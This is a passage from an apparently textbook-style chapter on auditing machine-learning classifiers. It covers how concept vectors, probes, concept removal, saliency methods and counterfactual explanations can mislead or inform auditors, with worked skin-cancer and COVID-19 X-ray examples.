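Even with well-chosen photographs, a concept vector can lead an auditor to report that a model uses a feature it ignores. Suppose a layer's activation has just two numbers. The first, "lesion", is 1 for every melanoma and 0 for every benign mole. The second, "ruler", is 1 if the photograph shows a ruler and 0 if it doesn't. The melanoma logit is

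$$z = 2\times\text{lesion}+0\times\text{ruler}$$

so adding a ruler never changes it. In the audit set, 80% of the photographs with rulers show melanoma, compared with 20% of the others. The activations then average (0.8, 1) with a ruler and (0.2, 0) without, and the difference-of-means CAV for "ruler" is (0.6, 1). The gradient is (2, 0) for every photograph, so every concept sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the TCAV score is 1. New random photographs from the same source would give much the same result, so the false alarm would also pass the significance test.

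If half of each group showed melanoma, the CAV would be (0, 1) and every sensitivity would be 0. But even a slight imbalance can bring the TCAV score back to 1, because the score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, regardless of their size. With melanoma in 51% of the ruler photographs and 49% of the others, the CAV is (0.02, 1) and the sensitivity is only 0.04, but the TCAV score is 1.

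A fitted probe avoids this mistake only if the layer encodes rulers cleanly. If the second number also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a logistic regression with plenty of data gives the two numbers weights of about 2.8 and 4, because the diagnosis helps predict whether there is a ruler. The TCAV score is 1 again. In all these versions of the example, the ruler is decodable even though the model doesn't use it.

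### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues designed ICON to prevent such false alarms by scoring all the concepts together, along with the diagnosis. It needs activations and labels but no gradients. After putting every variable on the same scale, it works in four steps:

1. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activation numbers that vary together most strongly. The statistical method for this is called partial least squares.
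2. Subtract what these mixes explain and look for the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each mix, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. The first concept gets all the variance it can explain, and each later one gets only what it adds.
4. Add up each concept's shares over all the mixes.

The result divides the layer's variance completely:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1$$

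where $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share of concept $c_k$, the diagnosis counts as one of the concepts, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of them explains. A large $\sigma^2$ warns the auditor that the list may be missing something, or that the layer encodes a concept in a way that a linear method can't detect.

In the ruler example, the diagnosis explains all the variance of the logit, so ICON attributes 0% of the variance to the ruler. If half of the photographs have rulers, a regression on the ruler alone would attribute 36% to it.

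The third step is a convention. When two concepts are correlated, the data can't determine which should be credited with the variance they share. Rane and colleagues chose to credit the stronger one because this reduces false alarms, but it can also make a real shortcut look small. If the logit is 2 × lesion + 1 × ruler, a ruler raises it half as much as a malignant lesion does, yet ICON gives the ruler only 9% of the logit's variance. The opposite order would give it 65%. The shares can also change abruptly. If the ruler's weight rises from 1.9 to 2.1, passing the lesion's weight of 2, the ruler's share goes from 19% to 81%.

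### What ICON's experiments support

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images, where they could set the importance of each concept. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven alternatives, including linear probes and two kinds of CAV. Of 100 possible concepts, 85 had no effect on the images. The error in the table is the fraction of the total importance that a method assigned to the wrong concepts. The last column gives the true importance of concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome.

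| Layer | ICON's error | Error of the best alternative | True importance of irrelevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 | 72–84% |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 | 32–46% |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1–2% |

ICON was clearly better in the hidden layers, mainly because it assigned lower scores to concepts that were merely correlated with real ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's scores for such concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's hardly changed. The comparison favours ICON somewhat. The researchers defined true importance as a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates, and they acknowledge that part of the error of probes and CAVs arises because their scores are on a different scale. They also generated the image features independently of one another, so the networks never had to combine two correlated features.

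The last column shows why variance is a poor measure of use. Even an error-free method would assign most of the second-to-last hidden layer's importance to things that play almost no part in the decision. At the logit, where variance does reflect the decision, an ordinary regression did about as well as ICON. An auditor therefore has to follow a concept through the layers and check whether it still explains variance at the logit. Even there, variance depends on how common the concept is. Only 260 of the study's 25,331 skin photographs are labeled "ruler", so rulers could decide the diagnosis in all 260 and still explain little of the overall variance.

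The skin-cancer tests included the network trained without pictures of a microscope lens, for which the linear probe gave a false positive. Both CAV methods also gave the lens high scores. ICON gave it less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on all nine audit sets, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In a second test, the researchers took pictures with the lens and added a timestamp, which was absent from every network's training data. ICON again stayed below 1%, while ordinary TCAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across the audit sets.

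These results are good evidence that ICON raises fewer false alarms, assuming that objects absent from a network's training data don't affect its output. Such an object could still change a logit by accident. Running the clean network on the same photographs with and without the lens would test this assumption directly.

The evidence that ICON detects real shortcuts is weaker. Across ten networks, as the proportion of training melanomas pictured with the lens rose from 0% to 90%, the lens's share at the logit rose from about 0% to 43%. But the researchers audited all ten on a set where lens and melanoma correlated at only 0.30, so the two shared little variance. If the two almost always occur together in an outside auditor's pictures, ICON's convention could attribute much of the lens's effect to the diagnosis.

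They also applied ICON to brain scans. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed more of the network's logit to the person's sex than to any other concept, and drinking added almost nothing beyond that. A network retrained on data balanced by sex reached only 53.3%. This suggests the data offered little else to learn, though the retrained network is not the one they audited.

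A second network estimated people's ages from their scans. After age itself, the linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest, while ICON gave every concept other than age less than 1%. Two statistical checks found no clear sign that the network used sex. One could not test employment status, because the youngest group included no retired people, and the other found no significant dependence on it. Neither check changed anything inside the network. Because ICON is observational, Rane and colleagues recommend testing any concept it flags.

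### Removing a concept from the activations

An intervention changes the concept and records what happens to the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue the information in language models' activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which of that information the models use. Their method fits a linear probe and removes the probe's direction from the activation:

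$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. The method repeats this step with new probes until a linear probe can no longer find the concept. The model then finishes computing from the altered activation. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation in BERT between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the model depended on it.

In the ruler example, removing the correct vector (0, 1) sets the ruler number to zero and leaves the logit unchanged, so the auditor correctly concludes that the model ignores rulers. Removing the confounded vector (0.6, 1) moves a photograph of a melanoma with a ruler from (1, 1) to about (0.29, −0.18) and lowers its logit from 2 to 0.59. The auditor would take this drop as strong evidence that the model uses rulers, but the logit fell because the removal also reduced the lesion number.

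The attempted removal leaves information about the ruler in the activations. What remains of each activation depends only on lesion − 0.6 × ruler, which has a different value for each of the four combinations of lesion and ruler. A nonlinear probe could therefore still identify every ruler, although a linear probe finds nothing.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make this objection more generally in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They argue that a probe is likely to use features other than the concept, so removing what the probe uses can destroy features that the task needs. *Probing via Prompting* acknowledges a similar problem with its own test, which removes 96 of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2. Removing them may also remove other information, so the damage can't be attributed to one property.

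*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses two measurements to test the objection. A removal is *complete* if a separate probe can no longer detect the concept, and *selective* if probes for other properties produce the same outputs as before. An auditor of a skin classifier would check that a separate probe can no longer detect rulers and that the outputs of probes for lesion features, such as irregular colour, have not changed. Removing the same number of random directions also helps, because it shows how much damage any removal would do.

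A model may still use a concept even if removing it from an activation doesn't change the output, because the same information can reach the output by another route, such as a skip connection. If the output does change, the cause may be that the altered activation is unlike anything the later layers received in training, not that the model uses the concept. Deletion tests on images have the same problem when they cover parts of an image with grey squares.

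### Evidence from language models

Several experiments from 2026 found concepts that probes decode easily but that have little effect on the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia language models of different sizes at eight stages of training. Linear probes identified the target property almost perfectly from the first stage. Xun then pushed the activations along each probe's direction and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. The effect was no clearer than that of random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, harmful in four, and helpful in one.

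The early training stages are weak evidence because the models could barely do the tasks yet. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.524, close to guessing. The later stages are more informative, since that figure eventually reached 0.909. But a direction that detects a property well may be the wrong one for changing it, as the previous section explained. Xun's result is therefore better evidence about the probe's direction than about whether the model uses the property.

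In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the direction of a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of simpler features, to rank 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to the feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

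Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using one half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were much closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Their ranking by alignment also ignored how active each feature was, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Removing features chosen with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers. An auditor therefore can't assume that the features with the largest probe weights are the ones that matter. The study doesn't show that the model ignores truth, since the researchers chose a probe direction already known to affect the answers.

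*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) separates the features that contribute to a probe's score from those that contribute to the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any generated word. For truthfulness, the same kind of removal changed 25% of the words. The difference between the effects on the probe and on the words is partly a result of the method, because the researchers removed only features that their analysis had not linked to the next word. Removing features that contributed to both the probe's score and the next word changed 38% of the words for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness, so the model does use some of what the probes detect.

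A search for a concept can also miss one that the model uses. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied language models acting as mortgage underwriters. Shifting the activations along a direction for race showed that this information affected credit decisions. A search with sparse autoencoders found no individual features for race, possibly because the information was spread over many features. An auditor who relied on that search alone could have cleared the models.

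### Whether the concepts reproduce the output

Some methods find their own concepts and give each one an importance for every class. If such an explanation is faithful, someone who combines the concepts as it says should get roughly the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, turn this idea into a test called SURF. It uses a *surrogate*, a simple formula that computes the output from the explanation alone:

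$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(h)$$

Here $P_k(h)$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in the activation $h$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for class $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted logit. One error measure averages the difference between the predicted and actual logits. The other compares the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EMD}=\frac12\sum_i\lvert p_i-\hat p_i\rvert$$

This is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap, averaged over the test images.

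The test would expose the false alarm about rulers. Suppose an explanation gives "lesion" an importance of 2 and "ruler" an importance of 1.2, which is the sensitivity obtained with the confounded vector. It then predicts a logit of 3.2 for a melanoma with a ruler, but the model's logit is 2. For a benign mole with a ruler, it predicts 1.2, but the model's logit is 0.

Kumar and Ahuja first checked SURF. They built a perfect explanation from the network's own final weights, then randomised its importances, and then its concepts as well. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. An earlier measure still gave a perfect score after the importances were randomised, because it didn't use them. One version of another measure gave the fully random explanation a better score than the perfect one.

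They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures of objects, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Five of the methods nearly always picked the model's top class, but even the best of them misplaced about a fifth of the probability on average. This error matters for a device whose decision depends on a threshold. If the model gives melanoma a probability of 0.95 and the explanation ranks it first at 0.55, the explanation has the right class but would lead to the wrong decision at any threshold between those values.

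Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Their test is strict because the formula uses the importances as literal weights, so a method that ranked the concepts correctly but on a different scale would also fail. The test covers only the final layer, where the model's computation is linear, and it doesn't apply to TCAV scores, which don't predict the output.

Even a perfect match may not show which concept the model uses. If every melanoma in the audit set had a ruler and no benign mole did, "2 × lesion" and "2 × ruler" would reproduce the logits equally well. To distinguish them, the auditor needs photographs of melanomas without rulers or benign moles with them.

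### Editing the input

Auditors can make such photographs by adding a ruler to some pictures and removing it from others. This method needs no concept vector, so it avoids the risk that the vector represents something other than the concept. In the worked example, the logit stays the same for every edited picture, so the false alarm disappears.

Rane and colleagues used a test of this kind to measure how much each of their networks relied on the lens. They ran each network on the same test pictures twice, once with the lens added to some of the melanomas and once without it, and compared its accuracy. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the lens in 10% of melanomas to 7.0 points for the one trained with it in 90%.

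The 7-point fall is in *balanced accuracy*, which normally averages the share of correct answers over all the classes. There were nine classes and only the melanoma pictures had changed, so the share of melanomas the network caught fell by roughly 60 percentage points once the lens was gone. An auditor should ask for the result for each class, because a failure this large in one class can look small in the average. The test also left out benign moles with a lens, which would have shown how many false alarms the lens causes.

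An edit can change more than the feature being tested. A pasted ruler has sharp borders and covers some skin, so the auditor should also paste in a plain patch of the same size and check whether that changes the logit too. The finding applies only to the kinds of ruler tested, as the differences between Winkler and colleagues' six scale bars showed. An edit may also change information that the model can legitimately use. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests language models on credit, judicial and clinical decisions. It discards medical questions where biological sex could affect the right answer, then replaces gendered words in the rest with neutral ones.

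The same work compares these edits with pushing the model's activations along a vector for gender or race. An auditor may need to use a vector for a property such as sex in a brain scan, which no simple edit would remove. The result then depends on the vector again, so the auditor should first check that the push changes a separate probe's reading of sex but not its readings of age and disease.

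## What an auditor can infer from explanations

An auditor can observe the effect of editing a photograph by running the classifier on the edited version, whereas a saliency map or a SHAP score leaves the auditor to infer that effect. Earlier sections covered noise, poor fillers and other practical faults, but even a perfectly computed explanation may support few conclusions about the model.

The theory covers *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate procedure computes after a model is trained. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats eight such methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LIME, as simple approximations of the model around an input. The methods differ in how large a neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. An auditor's conclusions beyond that neighbourhood depend on what else they know about the model.

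### One score for opposite models

Suppose a classifier's melanoma logit depends only on the strength of purple ink in the photograph. The patient's photograph has an ink strength of 1, and the auditor uses integrated gradients with a baseline of 0. The table gives the logit for four possible models, and each logit changes linearly between the values shown.

| Model | Logit at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Effect of slightly more ink | Score for ink |
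|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | Raises the logit | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.8 | Lowers the logit | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None | 1 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None | −3 |

The score depends only on the logits at 0 and 1, so it gives no information about what happens just around 1. A, B and C get the same score although each responds differently to slightly more ink. C and D get very different scores although they behave identically near the photograph.

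*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the baseline's output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient is not complete.

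The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. Second, for any behaviour in question within that range, the class of possible models must include one that behaves that way there and continues as a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

The proof generalises the table. For a model that depends on one feature, the two properties force the score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. One can therefore fix any behaviour near the photograph and adjust the model elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. Two models that differ in exactly the way the auditor cares about can then share a score, and any rule based on the score must treat them alike. In symbols,

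$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}$$

where Sens is the rule's lowest probability of flagging a model that has the suspected behaviour, and Spec is its lowest probability of clearing a model that doesn't. A rule that is sure to flag at least 90% of the first kind can't be sure of clearing more than 10% of the second. An auditor who ignored the explanation and flagged nine models in ten at random would do equally well.

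The theorem is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attribution scores predicted the direction in which the output changed and which features had the largest effects. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test treated single pixels as features, which puts the methods at a disadvantage because an auditor usually wants to know about a whole object, such as a ruler. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

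The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that integrated gradients exactly measures a ruler's effect when the baseline is the same photograph without the ruler. That baseline lies inside the range in question, so the theorem's first assumption does not hold.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they prove that $n$ random queries within distance $\delta$ of the original value never flag an irrelevant feature and catch a relevant one with probability

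$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, and $L$, the limit on the model's rate of change, is 1. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.05, five queries detect a single relevant pixel 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may act together, the researchers estimate that a 90% detection rate takes about 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Nobody could search every possible change to a ruler this way, but an auditor needs only two queries to measure the effect of removing it, one with the ruler and one without.

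### Whether an explanation rules anything out

An auditor can also judge an explanation by which models it excludes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from the class of models that the auditor considers possible. The prediction for one photograph narrows this class to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give the same output for that photograph. Adding the explanation narrows it to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the models that also give the same explanation.

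Excluding a few odd models isn't enough. To count as *informative*, the explanation has to reduce the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

The $x_i$ are random inputs, each $\sigma_i$ is a random label of 1 or −1, and the supremum selects the models that fit those labels best. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels scores 1, and a class with only one model scores 0.

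If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the output and gradient at one photograph determine the whole model, so the complexity falls to 0 and the gradient is highly informative. If the auditor knows only that the output stays within 0.01 of some linear function, a slope measured at one point reveals almost nothing about the underlying line. For example, the model could be $0.5x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, whose slope varies between −9.5 and 10.5 even though the line's slope is 0.5.

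The proof for differentiable functions uses the same idea. It starts with the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around the photograph, so that its gradient at the photograph matches the explanation. The region can be small enough to avoid all $n$ random inputs, so the altered function fits the labels as well as before, and the complexity remains 1 after the explanation.

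The results for other explanations, including anchors and counterfactual explanations, follow the same pattern. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "income below 20,000 and age below 30", that defines a region where most inputs get the same class as the input being explained. A *counterfactual explanation* is a similar input that gets a different class.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
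|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is bounded and can't change faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, when some inputs in the region get another class | Every input in the region gets the same class |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, when the input is merely similar | No closer input gets a different class |

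Each condition in the last column is a guarantee about either the model or the explanation. A provider could also guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the photograph. This would make the gradient informative for any differentiable model with bounded gradients. The stability scores described earlier do not guarantee this, because they come from only a sample of altered photographs.

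The definition also separates information from faithfulness. An "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing.

Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such guarantees, current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses. This goes further than their theorems, which treat informativeness as a yes-or-no property. They acknowledge that they can't yet say how smooth a model must be before its gradients are useful in practice. They also cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, and they expect that integrated gradients might behave differently from the plain gradient. Under their definition, no explanation can be informative to an auditor who has a copy of the weights, because only one model is then possible. A map may still help that auditor notice something in millions of weights.

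### Checking explanations from an untrusted provider

The provider of an explanation may have reasons to give a false one. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that screens job applications and gives each applicant a decision with an explanation. A group of applicants pools these to check whether the explanations match the decisions. The applicants can't see the model or submit inputs of their own.

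Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. An anchor fits this description directly. A gradient implies a linear rule in a small ball, but SHAP scores don't fit. The explanation for one applicant fails if its rule is wrong for more than a chosen share of the people in its region, and the auditor wants to know how many explanations fail. This requires other applicants who happen to fall in the same regions. The *locality* $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditor, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of applicants is at most

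$$n=\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The number of applicants needed therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. A matching procedure succeeds with a number that grows at the same rate.

An auditor can't avoid the problem by pooling weak evidence from many regions. Suppose one company's rules are each wrong for 25% of the people in their regions, while another's are perfect in half the regions and wrong for 50% of people in the rest. If the auditor tolerates errors of up to 30%, none of the first company's explanations fail, but half of the second's do. With only one other applicant in each region, the auditor sees a disagreement 25% of the time for both companies and can't tell them apart. The proof extends this to models that an auditor can't distinguish without many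 applicants in the same region.

The regions can be extremely small when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres, where the middle sphere is in a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, either a linear rule in a ball is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is a third for two features, about one in 20,000 for ten, and less than $10^{-47}$ for 100. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect saliency maps of photographs to have the same problem, but don't measure it. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) applies its own theory to anchors and reports further support for the negative result.

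An auditor who can choose the queries needs far fewer inputs to check an explanation that covers a small region. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) proposes checking an anchor by sampling inputs inside its region and counting how many get the stated class. By a standard bound, 738 samples are enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. If the region held one photograph in a million, an auditor who could only collect random photographs would need about 738 million to get as many inside it. Realistic inputs within the region are hard to produce, though, and harder for images than for tabular data such as loan applications.

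### When one query is enough

Yadav and colleagues also show that explanations can let an auditor use far fewer queries. They assume that the owner answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the type of model and can choose the inputs. The auditor wants to know whether changing one particular feature alone can ever change the predicted class. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different classes, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

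For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual explanation settles the question. Suppose a lender approves applicants when

$$2\times\text{income}+1\times\text{savings}+0\times\text{sex}-10>0$$

The model refuses an applicant with the values (2, 1, 1), who scores −5. The closest point on the boundary is (4, 2, 1), and the closest approved applicant lies just beyond it. The difference between the refused applicant and the boundary point is (2, 1, 0), which is proportional to the model's weights because the shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. The third number is zero, so the weight for sex is also zero and the model ignores sex.

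The difference between an applicant and the explanation is proportional to the model's weights only if the explanation is the closest point on the decision boundary, even when that point describes an impossible applicant. If the software returned only possible applicants, sex could take just two values and the difference would no longer be proportional to the weights. The result also doesn't carry over to a deep network, because its boundary may have a different direction near other applicants.

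Anchors give no such guarantee. If a linear classifier without a constant term approves (3, 1), it also approves (6, 2) and every other positive multiple. An anchor that contains only those multiples is truthful but gives the auditor no information beyond the prediction. In the worst case, the number of queries therefore grows with the number of features, as it does without explanations. More typical anchors helped considerably in the experiments. On a dataset of people's incomes, they gave a smaller error in the estimated weights with fewer than half the queries.

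The researchers also tested decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the features. The explanation was the path of questions that led to the prediction. For a tree of depth 15 trained on credit-card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 without explanations. These counts may make the method look slightly better than it is, because it stops as soon as a path includes a question about sex, even though both answers to that question could lead to the same prediction.

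### Cooperative and adversarial audits

The favourable results for counterfactuals assume an honest owner. If the owner answered every query using a different model, no test of the answers could reveal the substitution, so Yadav and colleagues suggest handing the model to a trusted third party. If the owner reports predictions truthfully but is likely to lie about explanations, they advise auditors to ignore anchors and test pairs of inputs. Verifying the anchors to a similar precision would take more queries than the audit itself.

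In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly against relying on these explanations when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. An owner can alter a model so that its explanations mislead. Even without altering the model, an owner who sees the results first can choose the method and baseline that give the most favourable map. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access than the applicants in their setting could establish trust.

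When the developer and auditor cooperate, an explanation can provide a lead to test. For example, integrated gradients drew attention to the word "charles" in a question classifier. A false lead wastes some time, but testing exposes it. Günther and colleagues reply that good faith can't add information that the explanation lacks, and their theorems do hold for honest providers. Their objection matters most when the auditor finds nothing, because there is then no lead to test.

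### Interpretable models or guaranteed explanations

Some researchers would avoid these problems by using models that people can read directly. Rudin (2018) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) quotes her reasoning that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, which may be unacceptable when the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

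The theory partly supports this position, since explanations are most informative about models that are already simple. One of Günther and colleagues' examples makes the case especially well. A *generalised additive model* adds up one curve per feature:

$$f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

For a 40-year-old loan applicant, the SHAP score for age is exactly the height of the age curve at 40 minus the curve's average. If the curves can take very irregular shapes, this score is correct but uninformative, because it doesn't show whether the curve drops sharply at 41. An auditor who has the curve itself can check for such a drop directly.

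Rudin's reasoning is less persuasive as an objection to every use of explanations. To learn whether a ruler changes a diagnosis, an auditor needs one fact about the model, not a copy of it. The claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy also applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as income or age, and a single pixel of a mole has no such meaning. Angelakis's small transformer is partly interpretable because its patch scores average exactly to the logit, but people still can't read how the network computes each score. The case for an interpretable model is strong for a lending model with a few dozen features, but for the melanoma device it depends on whether anyone can build one that is accurate enough.

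Critics sometimes overstate the faults of post-hoc methods. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that these methods are unavoidably unstable because they replace a complex function with a simpler one, and that an unstable explanation is worse than none. But a gradient is computed from the network itself, not from a simpler replacement, and it changes slowly if the network is smooth enough. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends the value of post-hoc methods but recounts the criticism that they produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In the randomisation tests described earlier, that was true of guided backpropagation but not of the plain gradient or Grad-CAM.

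A third group of researchers wants explanations that come with proofs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites work of this kind on boosted trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. A perfect anchor or a truly closest counterfactual is informative even about a very complex model, because it shows that the model predicts the same class throughout a region. Proofs would also help in adversarial audits, provided the auditor can verify them against the model actually in use. However, Yadav and colleagues note that confirming that no closer counterfactual exists can be computationally hard for some types of model.

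The region also has to include the change the auditor cares about. A proof that the diagnosis stays the same when every pixel varies by one brightness level would not cover removing a ruler, which changes many pixels by far more.

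## What audits of medical classifiers have found and missed

Despite these limits, saliency maps have helped researchers find serious faults in medical classifiers. In the best-known case, involving COVID-19, the researchers then tested the hypotheses they had drawn from the maps.

### Markers in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the training data explained this accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 COVID-19 images found in publications and on websites and 112,120 images from an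 American hospital, then trained a standard convolutional network on it.

The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the original sources, although the Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. These results suggested that the networks relied on a shortcut but did not show what it was.

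To investigate which features the COVID-19 classifier relied on, the researchers drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, using X-rays without COVID-19 as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. These markers differed in style between the two sources of X-rays. The maps also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and arrows that appeared only in the COVID-19 images. For more leads, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed markers.

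The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the log odds of COVID-19, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the negative image, the log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For the positive image they fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed

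$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is the number that had a larger effect than the markers. The results were 0.005 for the negative image and 0.001 for the positive one, so four random patches beat the marker in the first case and none did in the second. The outputs also moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as a general reaction to a damaged picture. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

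These are large effects on individual images, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis. The maps also contributed less to the discovery than it may seem. The poor results in Spain were the first sign of a problem, and earlier work had already found pneumonia classifiers that relied on text in X-rays. Averaging the images from each source showed the differences in markers and borders without any classifier. The shoulders are a better example of a lead that came from the maps, which often highlighted them.

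DeGrave and colleagues also explain why testing a classifier at another hospital isn't enough. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals too. If one of these features predicts COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can rely on it without losing accuracy.

### The blind test

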